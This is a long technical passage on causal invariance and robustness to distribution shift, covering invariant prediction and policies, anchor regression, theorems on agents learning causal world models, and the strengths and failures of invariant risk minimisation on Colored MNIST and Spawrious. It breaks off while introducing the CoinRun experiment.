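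The theorem covers an enormous set of environments, but the result doesn't require all of them to occur. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) shows that the causal function is worst-case optimal over a set of interventions on the features if at least one of them removes the confounding, as random dyeing does. In linear models, this also holds if the interventions can make the features vary without limit in every direction. A nursery that thinks random dyeing is possible should therefore use water alone if it cares only about the worst case. If it thinks dyeing is possible but unlikely, it may reasonably prefer the formula with the lower average error.

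Causal parents can serve as C if all of them are observed and the shifts do not change the mechanism that produces the outcome. Other features may also qualify. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' method for finding C tests whether each subset of features gives prediction errors with the same distribution in all training environments, then keeps the subset that predicts best among those that pass. If the training environments are all alike, the method keeps every feature, including the spurious ones. No test on the training environments can show that the relationship will also hold in the target. This has to be assumed, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anything useful can be proved without a similar assumption.

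They also give a case where the causal predictor, which uses only the outcome's causes, does at least as well as a model trained on pooled data on average, not just in the worst case. Suppose the outcome affects a feature, as a heavy crop bends a plant's stem, and the strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If the strength averages zero, the causal predictor's average error in new environments is guaranteed to be no higher than the pooled model's. If the effect usually has the same sign, the guarantee holds only when its strength varies enough.

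*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) points out that the worst-case proof relies on constructing environments in which N can behave in any way. When only some mechanisms can change, using every stable feature is not always the most robust choice. The paper gives a counter-example and a condition on the graph under which the full stable set is optimal.

All of this assumes that g is known, which brings back the problem of overlap. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that if interventions can push features beyond the range of the training data, worst-case guarantees need strong assumptions about the shape of the function. The paper's method assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond the data. For the nursery, that would mean assuming that watering more than in the training data doesn't drown the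 roots.

### Invariant policies

A decision rule can fail in a new environment for the same reason a predictor can. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study an agent that observes some features, chooses an action based on them and receives a reward. The rule it uses to choose is its *policy*. The observed features and some hidden variables may arise differently in each environment, but the reward always depends on them and on the action in the same way.

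They prove that if there are no hidden variables, one can pool the data from all environments, use every feature and ignore causality. For a given set of features, each action then has the same expected reward in every environment, so the best action is also the same.

Hidden variables change this, as in this version of their example with simple numbers. A doctor chooses between two doses. The patient's benefit is T + U from the high dose and −(T + U) from the low one, plus noise. T is a measured trait, and U is an unmeasured genetic factor. A blood marker equals U plus noise in the first country and −U plus noise in the second. T, U and the marker's noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

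In the first country, the best policy gives the high dose when T plus half the marker is positive, and its average benefit is 0.98. A policy that uses only the sign of T averages 0.80. In the second country, the first policy's average falls to 0.33 because the marker's correlation with the benefit has reversed, while the T-only policy's average stays at 0.80.

T is an invariant set in this example because, given T, the expected benefit of each dose is the same in both countries. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove three things about policies that use only such a set. Among policies that use the same invariant set, the one that is best in the training environments is also best in every other environment. The best invariant policy never does worse than giving everyone the same dose. Under two further assumptions, it also has the highest worst-case reward of all policies, invariant or not. The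 first is that every hidden variable affects the reward directly. The second is that for each environment there is another with the same distribution of features, but in which the unstable features are unrelated to the hidden variables. In the example, that would be a country where the marker varies as much as before but is unrelated to U. The policy that relies on the marker averages 0.65 there, still below 0.80.

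The way earlier doctors chose doses can complicate the search for an invariant set in old records, a problem that doesn't arise in prediction. If they used the marker to choose doses, then a change in the marker also changed who got which dose, and T may look unstable when it isn't. Saengkyongam and colleagues deal with this by resampling the records to resemble data from doctors who ignored the marker.

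The researchers tested the method on records from about 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies with genes and other traits. They grouped 21 research centres into four environments that roughly matched continents, and evaluated each policy on the environment left out of training. The invariant policy did about as well as ordinary ones. They then hid two genetic factors and added an artificial marker whose link to those factors varied by environment. The invariant policy now did better in most environments, but in one the test failed to exclude the marker, possibly because its link to the hidden factors had varied too little among the other three. The gains thus came from a shift that the researchers had added, and the original data contained none that the method needed to correct.

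### When a non-causal feature replaces a missing cause

In practice, predictors restricted to causal features often fail to beat ordinary training, and Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, offer an explanation. Some causes may be unobserved, and a non-causal feature can then stand in for them, as greenness did for soil. Their model has this form:

Y = C1 + C2 + e

X = C1 − C2 + e′

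C1, C2 and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster observes C2 and X but not C1. For example, C1 could be soil, C2 water, and X the greenness of leaves that turn paler with heavy watering.

The best prediction from C2 alone is C2 itself, with a squared error of 2, to which C1 and e each contribute 1. Adding X reduces the error because X + C2 = C1 + e′, which is a noisy measurement of the hidden cause C1. The best estimate of C1 is half of that sum, so the best prediction becomes C2 + ½(X + C2), with a squared error of 1.5.

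Now suppose the target environment adds independent noise of variance k to X, perhaps because a cheaper camera measures leaf colour. The error with X rises to 1.5 + k/4, while the error with C2 alone stays at 2. Keeping X therefore increases the error once k exceeds 2.

A shift in the hidden cause has the opposite effect. If the mean of C1 rises by 2, the prediction from C2 reflects none of the rise, and its error becomes 2 + 4 = 6. The prediction with X reflects half of it, so its error is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The predictor that uses only the observed cause does much worse, even though the outcome's mechanism hasn't changed. The worst-case theorem doesn't cover that predictor here, because P(Y | C2) depends on the mean of C1. The same thing happened with the unrecorded gene.

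The choice between using X and dropping it is also cruder than it need be. Suppose the forecaster knows that the extra noise in X has variance at most k. For a prediction of the form C2 + b(X + C2), the largest possible error is

1 + (1 − b)² + (1 + k)b²

which is lowest at b = 1/(2 + k).

| Largest extra noise, k | Worst error with b = ½ | Worst error with C2 alone | Best b | Its worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
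| 0 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
| 98 | 26.00 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

However large the bound, a little weight on X gives a better worst case than none, and the best predictor approaches the causal one only as k grows without limit. This is consistent with the theorem because its set of environments includes some where X has no connection to C1, while noise of bounded variance only weakens that connection. Preparing for a shift that doesn't happen increases the error modestly here. With b set to 0.25 for k = 2, the error without any extra noise is 1.625 instead of 1.5.

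### Anchor regression

The calculation above needs a value for k. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) take a similar approach but learn from the training data which kinds of shift to expect. They note that guarding against bounded measurement noise amounts to least squares with a penalty on large weights, though their own method uses a different penalty. The extra kb² in the error formula is the penalty on large weights.

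It requires an *anchor*, a recorded variable that comes from outside the system and makes the training data vary, such as the site or batch that each record belongs to. The method splits each prediction error into the part that the anchor predicts linearly and the remainder, then chooses the weights that minimise

average squared remainder + γ × average squared anchor part

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises errors that differ systematically between sites. As γ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variables regression, a standard way to estimate causal effects from an outside source of variation. That limit gives the causal weights only if the anchor affects the outcome solely through the observed features and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

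Suppose Zuo and Wang's data come from several sites, and the camera at each site adds its own constant to X. The constants average zero and have variance a². With site as the anchor, the best weight is b = 1/(2 + γa²), so γa² takes the place of k. Setting γ = 4, for example, protects against cameras that are off by up to twice the standard deviation of the constants in training. As γ grows, b approaches zero, leaving only C2.

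If the sites instead differ in the average level of C1, anchor regression moves the weight in the opposite direction. The best weight is (1 + γm²)/(2 + γm²), where m² is the variance of the site averages, and it rises towards 1 as γ grows. At b = 1 the prediction is X + 2C2, which gives full weight to the non-causal feature X. This predictor withstands these shifts best because its error, e − e′, contains neither C1 nor C2. The variance of that error stays at 2 however far the mean of C1 moves, whereas the error of the predictor based on C2 alone grows without limit.

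Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the anchor affect the hidden causes or the outcome directly. Their method gives up recovering the causal weights and in return protects against shifts, but only of the kinds that occurred between the training sites.

### Reading the shift from unlabelled data

A forecaster may have plenty of data on C2 and X from the target environment before any outcomes are available. Zuo and Wang's selection method uses this *unlabelled* data to choose which features to use. It fits one predictor for each subset of features on the pooled training data, then measures every predictor's error in each training environment. It also summarises each environment by statistics of its features alone, such as their variances and correlations. From these errors and summaries it learns a rule, for instance a small decision tree, that maps a summary to the subset with the lowest expected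 error. In the target environment it computes the same summary and applies the rule.

In their model, the variance of X minus the variance of C2 is 2 without shifts. Extra noise in X raises this difference to 2 + k. The difference doesn't change when C2 varies more, because both variances rise equally, or when the mean of C1 changes. If those are the only possible shifts, the forecaster can estimate k from unlabelled data and drop X when the difference exceeds 4.

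Zuo and Wang simulated these three shifts, with 20 training environments for each and 100 observations per environment. The method's average error in new environments was 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always using X and 3.38 for never using it. When outcomes in training were very noisy and each environment had only five observations, the method's error was 3.96, worse than the 3.34 from always using X. If no training environment had disturbed X, the method never learned to drop X.

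The gains on real data were smaller. For hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each day as an environment and four weather measurements as features, the method's error was 33.78, against 35.08 for least squares. Anchor regression gave nearly the same result as least squares because the selected γ was 1. A method that uses only features with a stable relationship to the outcome found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.44. A model that let every weight vary with the day's summary had the lowest error, 30.37. But this flexibility is risky when the target is far from the training environments. In census data on income, with states as environments and a fixed summary of each, the flexible model's error for Alaska was 24.11, against 0.89 for the selection method and 0.78 for least squares.

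Some shifts cannot be told apart using C2 and X alone. Suppose the variance of X has risen by 6. The extra variation may come from C1, as on a hill with patchier soil, or from noise in the measurement of X. The joint distribution of C2 and X is exactly the same either way. Using X gives an error of 3 in both cases, while dropping it gives 8 if the cause is C1 and 2 if the cause is measurement noise. No rule based on C2 and X can therefore make the right choice in both cases. A change in the mean of X poses the same problem, because either the soil or the camera could have produced it.

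Zuo and Wang study linear models with shifts in means and added noise. They prove that the means and covariances of the features identify the best subset if shifts that affect these quantities in the same way also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and its covariances with the features. This condition can fail only if some cause of the outcome is unobserved.

A forecaster who can't tell which shift occurred can still compare expected errors. Dropping X reduces the error by 1 if the camera changed and raises it by 5 if the soil did, so it lowers the expected error only if the camera is more than five times as likely to be the cause. Better information would have to come from outside the features. Someone may know that the camera was replaced, or the nursery can wait for a few dozen harvests from the hill, where the variance of yields would be 9 if the soil had become patchier and 3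 if only the camera had changed.

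## Theory: whether robust decisions require a causal model

The hospital and the forecaster in the previous section could recalculate their choices because somebody had given them a causal graph. An agent without one, such as a neural network that has learned other useful regularities, might adapt just as well. The transport formula can't settle whether it would, because the formula assumes a causal graph.

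In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and Everitt point out that its theorem proves less than the title suggests. It shows that some optimal regulator responds to the system's state without randomising, but the response could be the same in every state. A regulator that ignores the state, such as a heater fixed at one setting, could therefore count as a model of the system. Richens and Everitt's own theorems concern agents whose decisions stay good under a very large set of shifts.

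### Decisions and shifts

They describe a decision with a *causal influence diagram*, which adds a decision node and a utility node to a causal graph. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent observes before choosing. The utility node represents what the agent wants, and its value is a known function of its causal parents. All other variables belong to the environment, and the agent may observe only some of them.

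In the nursery, the staff could observe a plant's greenness and then decide whether to keep the plant. Utility is the plant's yield minus the cost of its bed if they keep it, and zero if they don't.

The theorems assume first that the decision does not affect any environment variable that in turn affects utility. Keeping or discarding a plant satisfies this assumption but watering it does not, so the theorems cover selecting and exclude most cases of setting. They also assume that the best policy depends on the environment, because if one action were always best, an agent could take it without knowing anything about the environment.

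The shifts are *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Such a rule might set it to a constant, add a fixed amount or swap yes and no. Richens and Everitt exclude rules that depend on other variables because these may not make sense without the graph. For example, making soil depend on greenness creates a loop if greenness already depends on soil. A *mixture* applies one of several local interventions, chosen at random with stated probabilities. The agent must also cope when some of its observations are hidden.

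By Theorem 1, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of utility. In the nursery, these variables include greenness, which affects utility only by informing the staff. The exceptions are problems whose numbers happen to cancel, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but only the outcome's average matters.

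Theorem 2 covers suboptimal agents whose regret stays below some limit δ in every shifted environment. Their policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack weak ones.

Theorem 3 gives the converse, that a correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find the best policy for any utility function of its variables, under any soft intervention. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is proportionally small.

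### Reading a model off decisions

Suppose action 1 beats action 2 by 2 units in one environment and loses by 3 in another. If the first environment occurs with probability q, the expected advantage of action 1 is 2q − 3(1 − q), or 5q − 3. An optimal agent switches from action 2 to action 1 when q rises above 0.6. An observer who knows only the value of q at which the agent switches can work out the ratio of the gain to the loss. If the observer also knows the loss, they can work out the gain.

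An agent allowed a regret of 0.5 can take either action when the expected advantage is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it may switch at any q from 0.5 to 0.7. An observer who knew the loss and assumed the agent was optimal would infer a gain of 3 from a switch at 0.5, and about 1.3 from a switch at 0.7.

To show how switching points reveal a causal graph, Richens and Everitt use a doctor who decides whether to prescribe pain relief. Two diseases, X and Y, affect how much the drug helps. Nobody can observe the diseases, but an experimenter can give or cure them. Suppose the drug's benefit minus its cost is as follows:

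| | Y present | Y absent |
|---|---|---|
| X present | +3 | −1 |
| X absent | +2 | −3 |

An experimenter who knows this table can work out how the diseases are related by watching an optimal doctor. The experimenter gives everyone X and leaves Y to its usual causes. The doctor prescribes the drug, which shows that its average benefit is positive. The experimenter then mixes in patients with neither disease, for whom the drug does 3 units of net harm, and tells the doctor the proportions. The doctor stops prescribing when the original group falls below 60% of the total. At 60%, the benefit to that group balances the harm to the others, so the group's average benefit is 2. If a share p of the group has Y, the table gives 3p − (1 − p) = 2, so p is 0.75.

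Next, the experimenter cures everyone of X. The doctor now withholds the drug, so the experimenter mixes in patients with both diseases, who each gain 3 units from the drug. The doctor starts prescribing when the original group falls below two-thirds of the total, so the drug must do an average net harm of 1.5 units in the original group, and 30% of that group must have Y. Y is more common when X is present, so X affects Y.

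Setting Y and repeating the procedure shows that 40% of patients have X whether or not they have Y, so Y does not affect X. The observer now knows the direction of the arrow and every probability in the model without having examined a patient.

The general proof works backwards from utility in the same way. It starts with a direct cause of utility, fixes the other variables to determine which of them make a difference, and then moves on to that variable's own causes. When a variable matters only because the agent observes it, the proof hides the agent's other observations.

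If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.5, the same switching points give only ranges. The share with Y is between 0.54 and 0.96 among patients given X, and between 0.15 and 0.45 among those cured of it. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still conclude that X affects Y. But when everyone has Y, the share with X could be anything from 0 to 1, because X then changes the drug's benefit by only 1 unit. The observer therefore can't tell whether Y affects X, and the method leaves that arrow out.

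Richens and Everitt simulated the procedure on 1,000 environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They drew the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. With a regret limit of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before the shift, the procedure found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing.

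The program in this simulation calculated the best decision from the true model, but chose at random whenever both decisions were within the regret limit. The result shows that the procedure tolerates random choices within that limit. Because no agents were trained, it does not show how trained systems adapt.

### Known shifts and unknown ones

The doctor observes nothing about the patients, yet changes the prescription when the population changes. The theorems assume that the agent knows about the shift without learning of it from any variable in the diagram. Real agents usually have to infer a shift from what they observe, so one can object that the theorems describe an unrealistic agent.

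Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift makes the task easier. An agent that copes without this information would also cope with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge needed for known shifts is therefore needed for unknown ones too. The logic is sound, but the theorem only describes agents that cope, and there may be none when the shift is unknown. Suppose the doctor can't tell whether everyone has been given X or everyone has been cured of both diseases. Prescribing risks a regret of 3 and withholding risks 2. Even the best random mixture, prescribing 40% of the time, has a regret of 1.2 in both cases, and knowing the causal graph would not lower it.

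The theorems also imply that an algorithm can achieve low regret under all these shifts only if its data and built-in assumptions are enough to identify the graph. Complete records of a feature and an outcome from one environment are consistent with a causal arrow in either direction, as with storks and births, so without further assumptions no algorithm can adapt to every shift in both. Unlabelled data from another environment may help identify the direction. If the outcome's distribution is known to have shifted there and the feature's distribution has shifted with it, the outcome affects the feature.

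### Narrow sets of shifts

The theorems assume that an agent makes good decisions under interventions on every environment variable, including hidden ones, and under all mixtures of those interventions. Few real agents face such a wide range of shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts still encode some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

The doctor example shows how much less. Suppose only the share of patients with X ever changes. The drug gives patients with X an average benefit of 2 units and does 1.5 units of harm to the rest, so the doctor should prescribe it whenever more than three-sevenths of patients have X. This rule is optimal under every shift in the set.

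But a doctor could reach the same rule from a false model in which X has no effect on Y and about 47% of patients have Y regardless. The threshold would still be three-sevenths, so the doctor's decisions would be perfect, and an observer could not learn from them whether the diseases are related. To expose the difference, the experimenter would have to change something else, for example by giving everyone X and mixing in patients with neither disease. A doctor using the false model would then switch at about 77% instead of 60%.

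An ordinary predictor can also do well in several new environments without containing a causal model, if the environments differ in only a few ways. The theorems therefore do not imply that causal methods will beat ordinary training on a particular benchmark. Whether they do depends on which mechanisms changed between the benchmark's environments.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, claims more broadly that any learning algorithm with guarantees in new environments must encode causal structure, and that any predictor that uses spurious features has a higher maximum error than the causal predictor. The short proof of this "necessity theorem" assumes that every feature with a stable relationship to the outcome is causal, but some stable correlations are not causal, such as the one between tides and moonlight. The proof also infers that if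 a feature's relationship to the outcome changes, using that feature must raise the maximum error. Zuo and Wang's model is a counter-example when the shifts are bounded, since a small weight on the non-causal feature lowered the maximum error.

### Whether the agent contains the model

An agent need not contain a separate model just because an observer can recover one from its policy. The doctor could work from a printed list that gives a decision for every mixture of patients, with no entry about diseases causing each other. The observer could still calculate the causal model from that list. Similarly, economists can reconstruct a utility function from consistent bets without showing that the bettor calculates with one.

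Richens and Everitt accurately describe the policy and the model as informationally equivalent. Their phrase "learned a causal model" can also be read to mean that the agent uses such a model when deciding, which is a stronger claim. Evidence for that claim has to come from the agent's internals. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activations, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

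The theorems do not show that training will produce a causal model either. Training across many environments rewards an agent for having one, but if the data can't identify the causal graph, the agent will fail to learn it or adapt.

### Many goals in one environment

The nursery's watering plans fall outside these theorems because water affects yield. Most problems in which an agent acts repeatedly, such as steering a robot, also fall outside them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies such problems by varying the goal and keeping the environment fixed. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous. It can refer to video generators or learned simulators, but here it means an approximate table of transition probabilities, the chance of each next state after each action in each state.

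Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities stay constant. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

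√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal and 0.14 if it succeeds half as often as it could.

The proof again relies on a switching point. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 35% of pushes. It can achieve its goal either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in 20 pushes, or by pressing a green button and then having it open more than k times. An optimal robot presses green when k is 6 or less and red when k is 7 or more. Dividing 7 by 20 gives 0.35, which matches the rate at which the door opens.

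Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot derive useful limits on any transition probability from such an agent's optimal policy. The pain-relief doctor also makes a single decision with an immediate result, but in that case the observer gets the information by varying the environment.

They also tested a version of their procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

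The recovered table is causal in that it gives the effects of the agent's own actions, but it does not in general show how variables within a state affect each other. If a state consists of X and Y at the same moment and X affects Y, almost every such table is also consistent with Y affecting X. An agent can plan perfectly from the table without knowing which direction is correct. A gardening robot that cannot directly change leaf colour could achieve every possible goal at home, yet lack the information to predict what greenness would indicate on a hill where someone waxes the leaves. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

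*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin between the red and green buttons every time, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

The theorem also holds if the agent observes only part of its surroundings, or even if all states look the same to it. The goals in the proof refer to the true states, so the agent must know the probabilities to choose the right button. After that, it can wander at random until it has made the required number of attempts, since the goals set no time limit. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if delay is penalised.

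### Planning when the shift is unknown

Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to decisions that change the environment, because excluding such decisions mainly simplifies the proofs. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan announced such an extension in the title of a 2025 paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), they instead assume that the agent already has a causal model and ask how it can plan when it doesn't know which shift has occurred.

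A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of repeated decisions by an agent that can't fully observe its surroundings. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates them all after every observation. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's version, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of state and shift. Their example is a delivery rover that learned to drive in a city with mild weather and now works somewhere with different friction and visibility.

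Suppose the rover assigns equal probability to ice and dry ground. A move succeeds 90% of the time on dry ground and 50% of the time on ice. After one failed move, the probability of ice rises to 83%. If the direct route is worth 10 on dry ground and nothing on ice, and a detour is worth 6 on either, the rover should take the detour once the probability of ice exceeds 40%.

Each route's value is a linear function of the probability of ice, and the rover takes the route with the higher value. The best achievable value is therefore a convex curve made of straight pieces. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that it keeps this shape over any finite number of steps when the shift is unknown, so existing planning algorithms that rely on the shape still apply. The paper reports no experiments, and the proof does not show how much computation a realistic number of possible shifts would need.

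Observations may also fail to identify the shift, as with the nursery's soil and camera. In one of Ceriscioli and Mohan's examples, a fair coin starts to land heads 75% of the time. The shift may have turned half of the tails into heads, or it may have turned every tail into a head and half of the heads into tails. No number of tosses can distinguish these two shifts while the underlying coin stays fair. But if the underlying coin's rate of heads later rose to 80%, the observed rate would be 90% under the first and 60% under the second.

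## Controlled experiments with planted misleading cues

Researchers can test this theory by building a task that includes a misleading feature. Because they know which features affect the outcome and which are only correlated with it, they can change the misleading one alone and measure how much a trained system depended on it. They also control how strong the cue is and how completely its correlation with the outcome reverses. Such experiments can show that the mechanism operates and what strengthens it, but finding out how often it matters in practice requires tests on naturally occurring changes.

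### Colored MNIST

The best-known task of this kind comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues. They gave one label to images of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and another to images of 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the resulting label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the target environment.

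The digit's shape affects the label, and the label affects the colour. Colour still predicts the label better than shape does in training, so a model that minimises average error should rely on it. That model would be right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the target environment.

Ordinary training came close to this, with 17% accuracy in the target environment, far worse than guessing. A model that could not use colour, because it was trained on grey versions of the images, reached 73%. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), trained on the coloured images, reached 67%.

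*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces the images with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In the pooled training cases where the bits disagree, the label matches colour 65% of the time. Shape therefore affects the ordinary model's confidence but never its answer. Without the label noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and using colour would not improve a model's predictions.

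### How invariant risk minimisation works

IRM splits a model into a part that turns the input into features and a rule that predicts the label from those features. It accepts a set of features only if the same rule is the best possible in every training environment.

The label, shape and colour each take the value +1 or −1, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. In the first training environment, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.8 × colour, because colour is right in 90% of cases and wrong in 10%. In the second it is 0.6 × colour. No single rule based on colour is best in both, so IRM rejects colour. The best prediction from shape is 0.5 × shape in both environments, so IRM accepts shape. It would also accept features that contain no information about the label, since the best rule is then to predict zero in every environment. IRM therefore picks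 the features with the lowest training error among those that pass.

Enforcing this exactly is hard because it puts one optimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead. It multiplies all of the model's predictions by a number w, keeps w at 1, and calculates how quickly each environment's error would change if w moved. A slope other than zero means that bolder or more cautious predictions would suit that environment better. IRMv1 minimises the sum over training environments of

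error + λ × (slope of the error at w = 1)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider the rule 0.7 × colour, the best colour rule for the pooled data. Its errors in the two environments add up to 0.51, while those of 0.5 × shape add up to 0.75, so ordinary training prefers colour. But the colour rule has a slope of −0.07 in the first environment, where bolder predictions would help, and +0.07 in the second, where more cautious ones would. The squares add up to 0.0098. The shape rule has slopes of zero, so it beats this colour rule once λ exceeds about 24.

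### When the invariance test accepts the wrong features

The penalty checks only whether scaling all predictions together would reduce the error, and Kamath and colleagues found a case where this check is too weak. Suppose only 10% of labels are flipped, and colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the target environment. One predictor that uses both shape and colour has a slope of zero in both training environments. It is too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and these errors cancel in the slope. The method selects this predictor because it has a lower training error than the shape rule.

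In the target environment its error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the only harm here is misplaced confidence. Still, the method was designed to remove reliance on colour and has increased it. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments.

IRM can also fail when there are many misleading features and few environments. Suppose a model must tell photographs of cows from those of camels. In one country, the cow pictures are on average 1 unit greener and 2 units darker than the camel pictures. In another, they are 2 units greener and 1 unit darker. Neither difference is stable, but greenness plus darkness is 3 units higher for cows in both countries. If the features are equally noisy everywhere, the best rule for using this sum is the same in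 both countries, so IRM allows the model to use it. The sum will mislead the model in a country where cows are photographed on pale beaches.

A third training country, with differences of 1 and 1, would expose the problem, because no combination of the two features is equally informative in all three. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general result for data that are a linear mixture of normally distributed features. If there are more training environments than misleading features, IRM recovers the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses misleading features passes the test and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor. Under further conditions, a predictor that uses only misleading features can do the same. Photographs may contain many misleading features, so two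 or three training environments are unlikely to be enough.

If the mixture is not linear, having enough training environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features for inputs near the training data and every feature for all other inputs. Almost all training examples are in the first group, so the penalty is nearly zero and the predictor looks invariant. In an environment far enough from the training ones, almost every example is in the second group, and the predictor gives the same answers as one trained the ordinary way. If the misleading correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that this predictor exists and does well on IRM's objective, but not that a training algorithm would find it.

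Features that contain only some of the causes can also pass a test for invariance in every training environment and then fail when one of the missing causes shifts, as Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) show in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*.

### Later tests of IRM

Two of IRM's four inventors later took part in a stricter comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which included Colored MNIST and tested several ways of choosing training settings such as λ. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) kept the objective fixed and compared two algorithms for minimising it. One used a penalty, and the other used an augmented Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty during training until the constraint holds. The figures below are accuracies in the environment where colour agrees with the label in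 10% of images.

| Test | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, settings chosen on training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| The same, settings chosen on the target environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, penalty method | 10% | 23% |
| The same, augmented Lagrangian | 10% | 66% |

The first row follows from how the task works. Researchers normally keep the settings that give the best accuracy on held-out training data, where predicting from colour is 85% accurate and predicting from shape only 75%. Choosing settings this way therefore brings back the preference for colour that the penalty was supposed to remove. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) found the same conflict between training and target accuracy for every method it tried, and so chose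 settings by target accuracy, which people can't measure when preparing for an environment they haven't seen.

Batch size and starting point can also affect whether training finds an invariant solution. According to *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), the stricter comparison updated its models on fewer than 512 images at a time, compared with 25,000 in the original experiment, which makes invariance harder to learn. In the two-bit problem, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) found that the training objective often gets worse along the path from the ordinary solution to the invariant one. Training that starts near the colour solution would then have to get worse before it could improve.

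Even high accuracy can be misleading if it is measured in only one target environment. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) recommends testing at many levels of agreement between colour and label. A model that predicted the opposite of the label colour indicated in training would score 90% in the usual target environment, better than a model that read digits perfectly, but it would fail in any environment where colour usually matched the label again.

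Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) planted a more realistic cue in *Spawrious*, a set of about 152,000 computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version of the task, each breed appeared against its own background in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the target environment, every dog appeared against a background that had belonged to another breed in training.

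Across six versions, a small pretrained network averaged 63.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 60.6% with IRM, compared with 25% for guessing. CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar in all training environments, averaged 70.8%, and the best method averaged 71.9%. These pictures had no label noise, and ordinary training did much better than on Colored MNIST, although the backgrounds still caused errors. It is thus well established that ordinary training fails under planted shifts, but how badly it fails depends heavily on the experiment's design, and IRM does not reliably fix the problem.

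### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that has learned the wrong cue can act on it for a long time, whereas a wrong prediction in the image tasks changes nothing else. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach.

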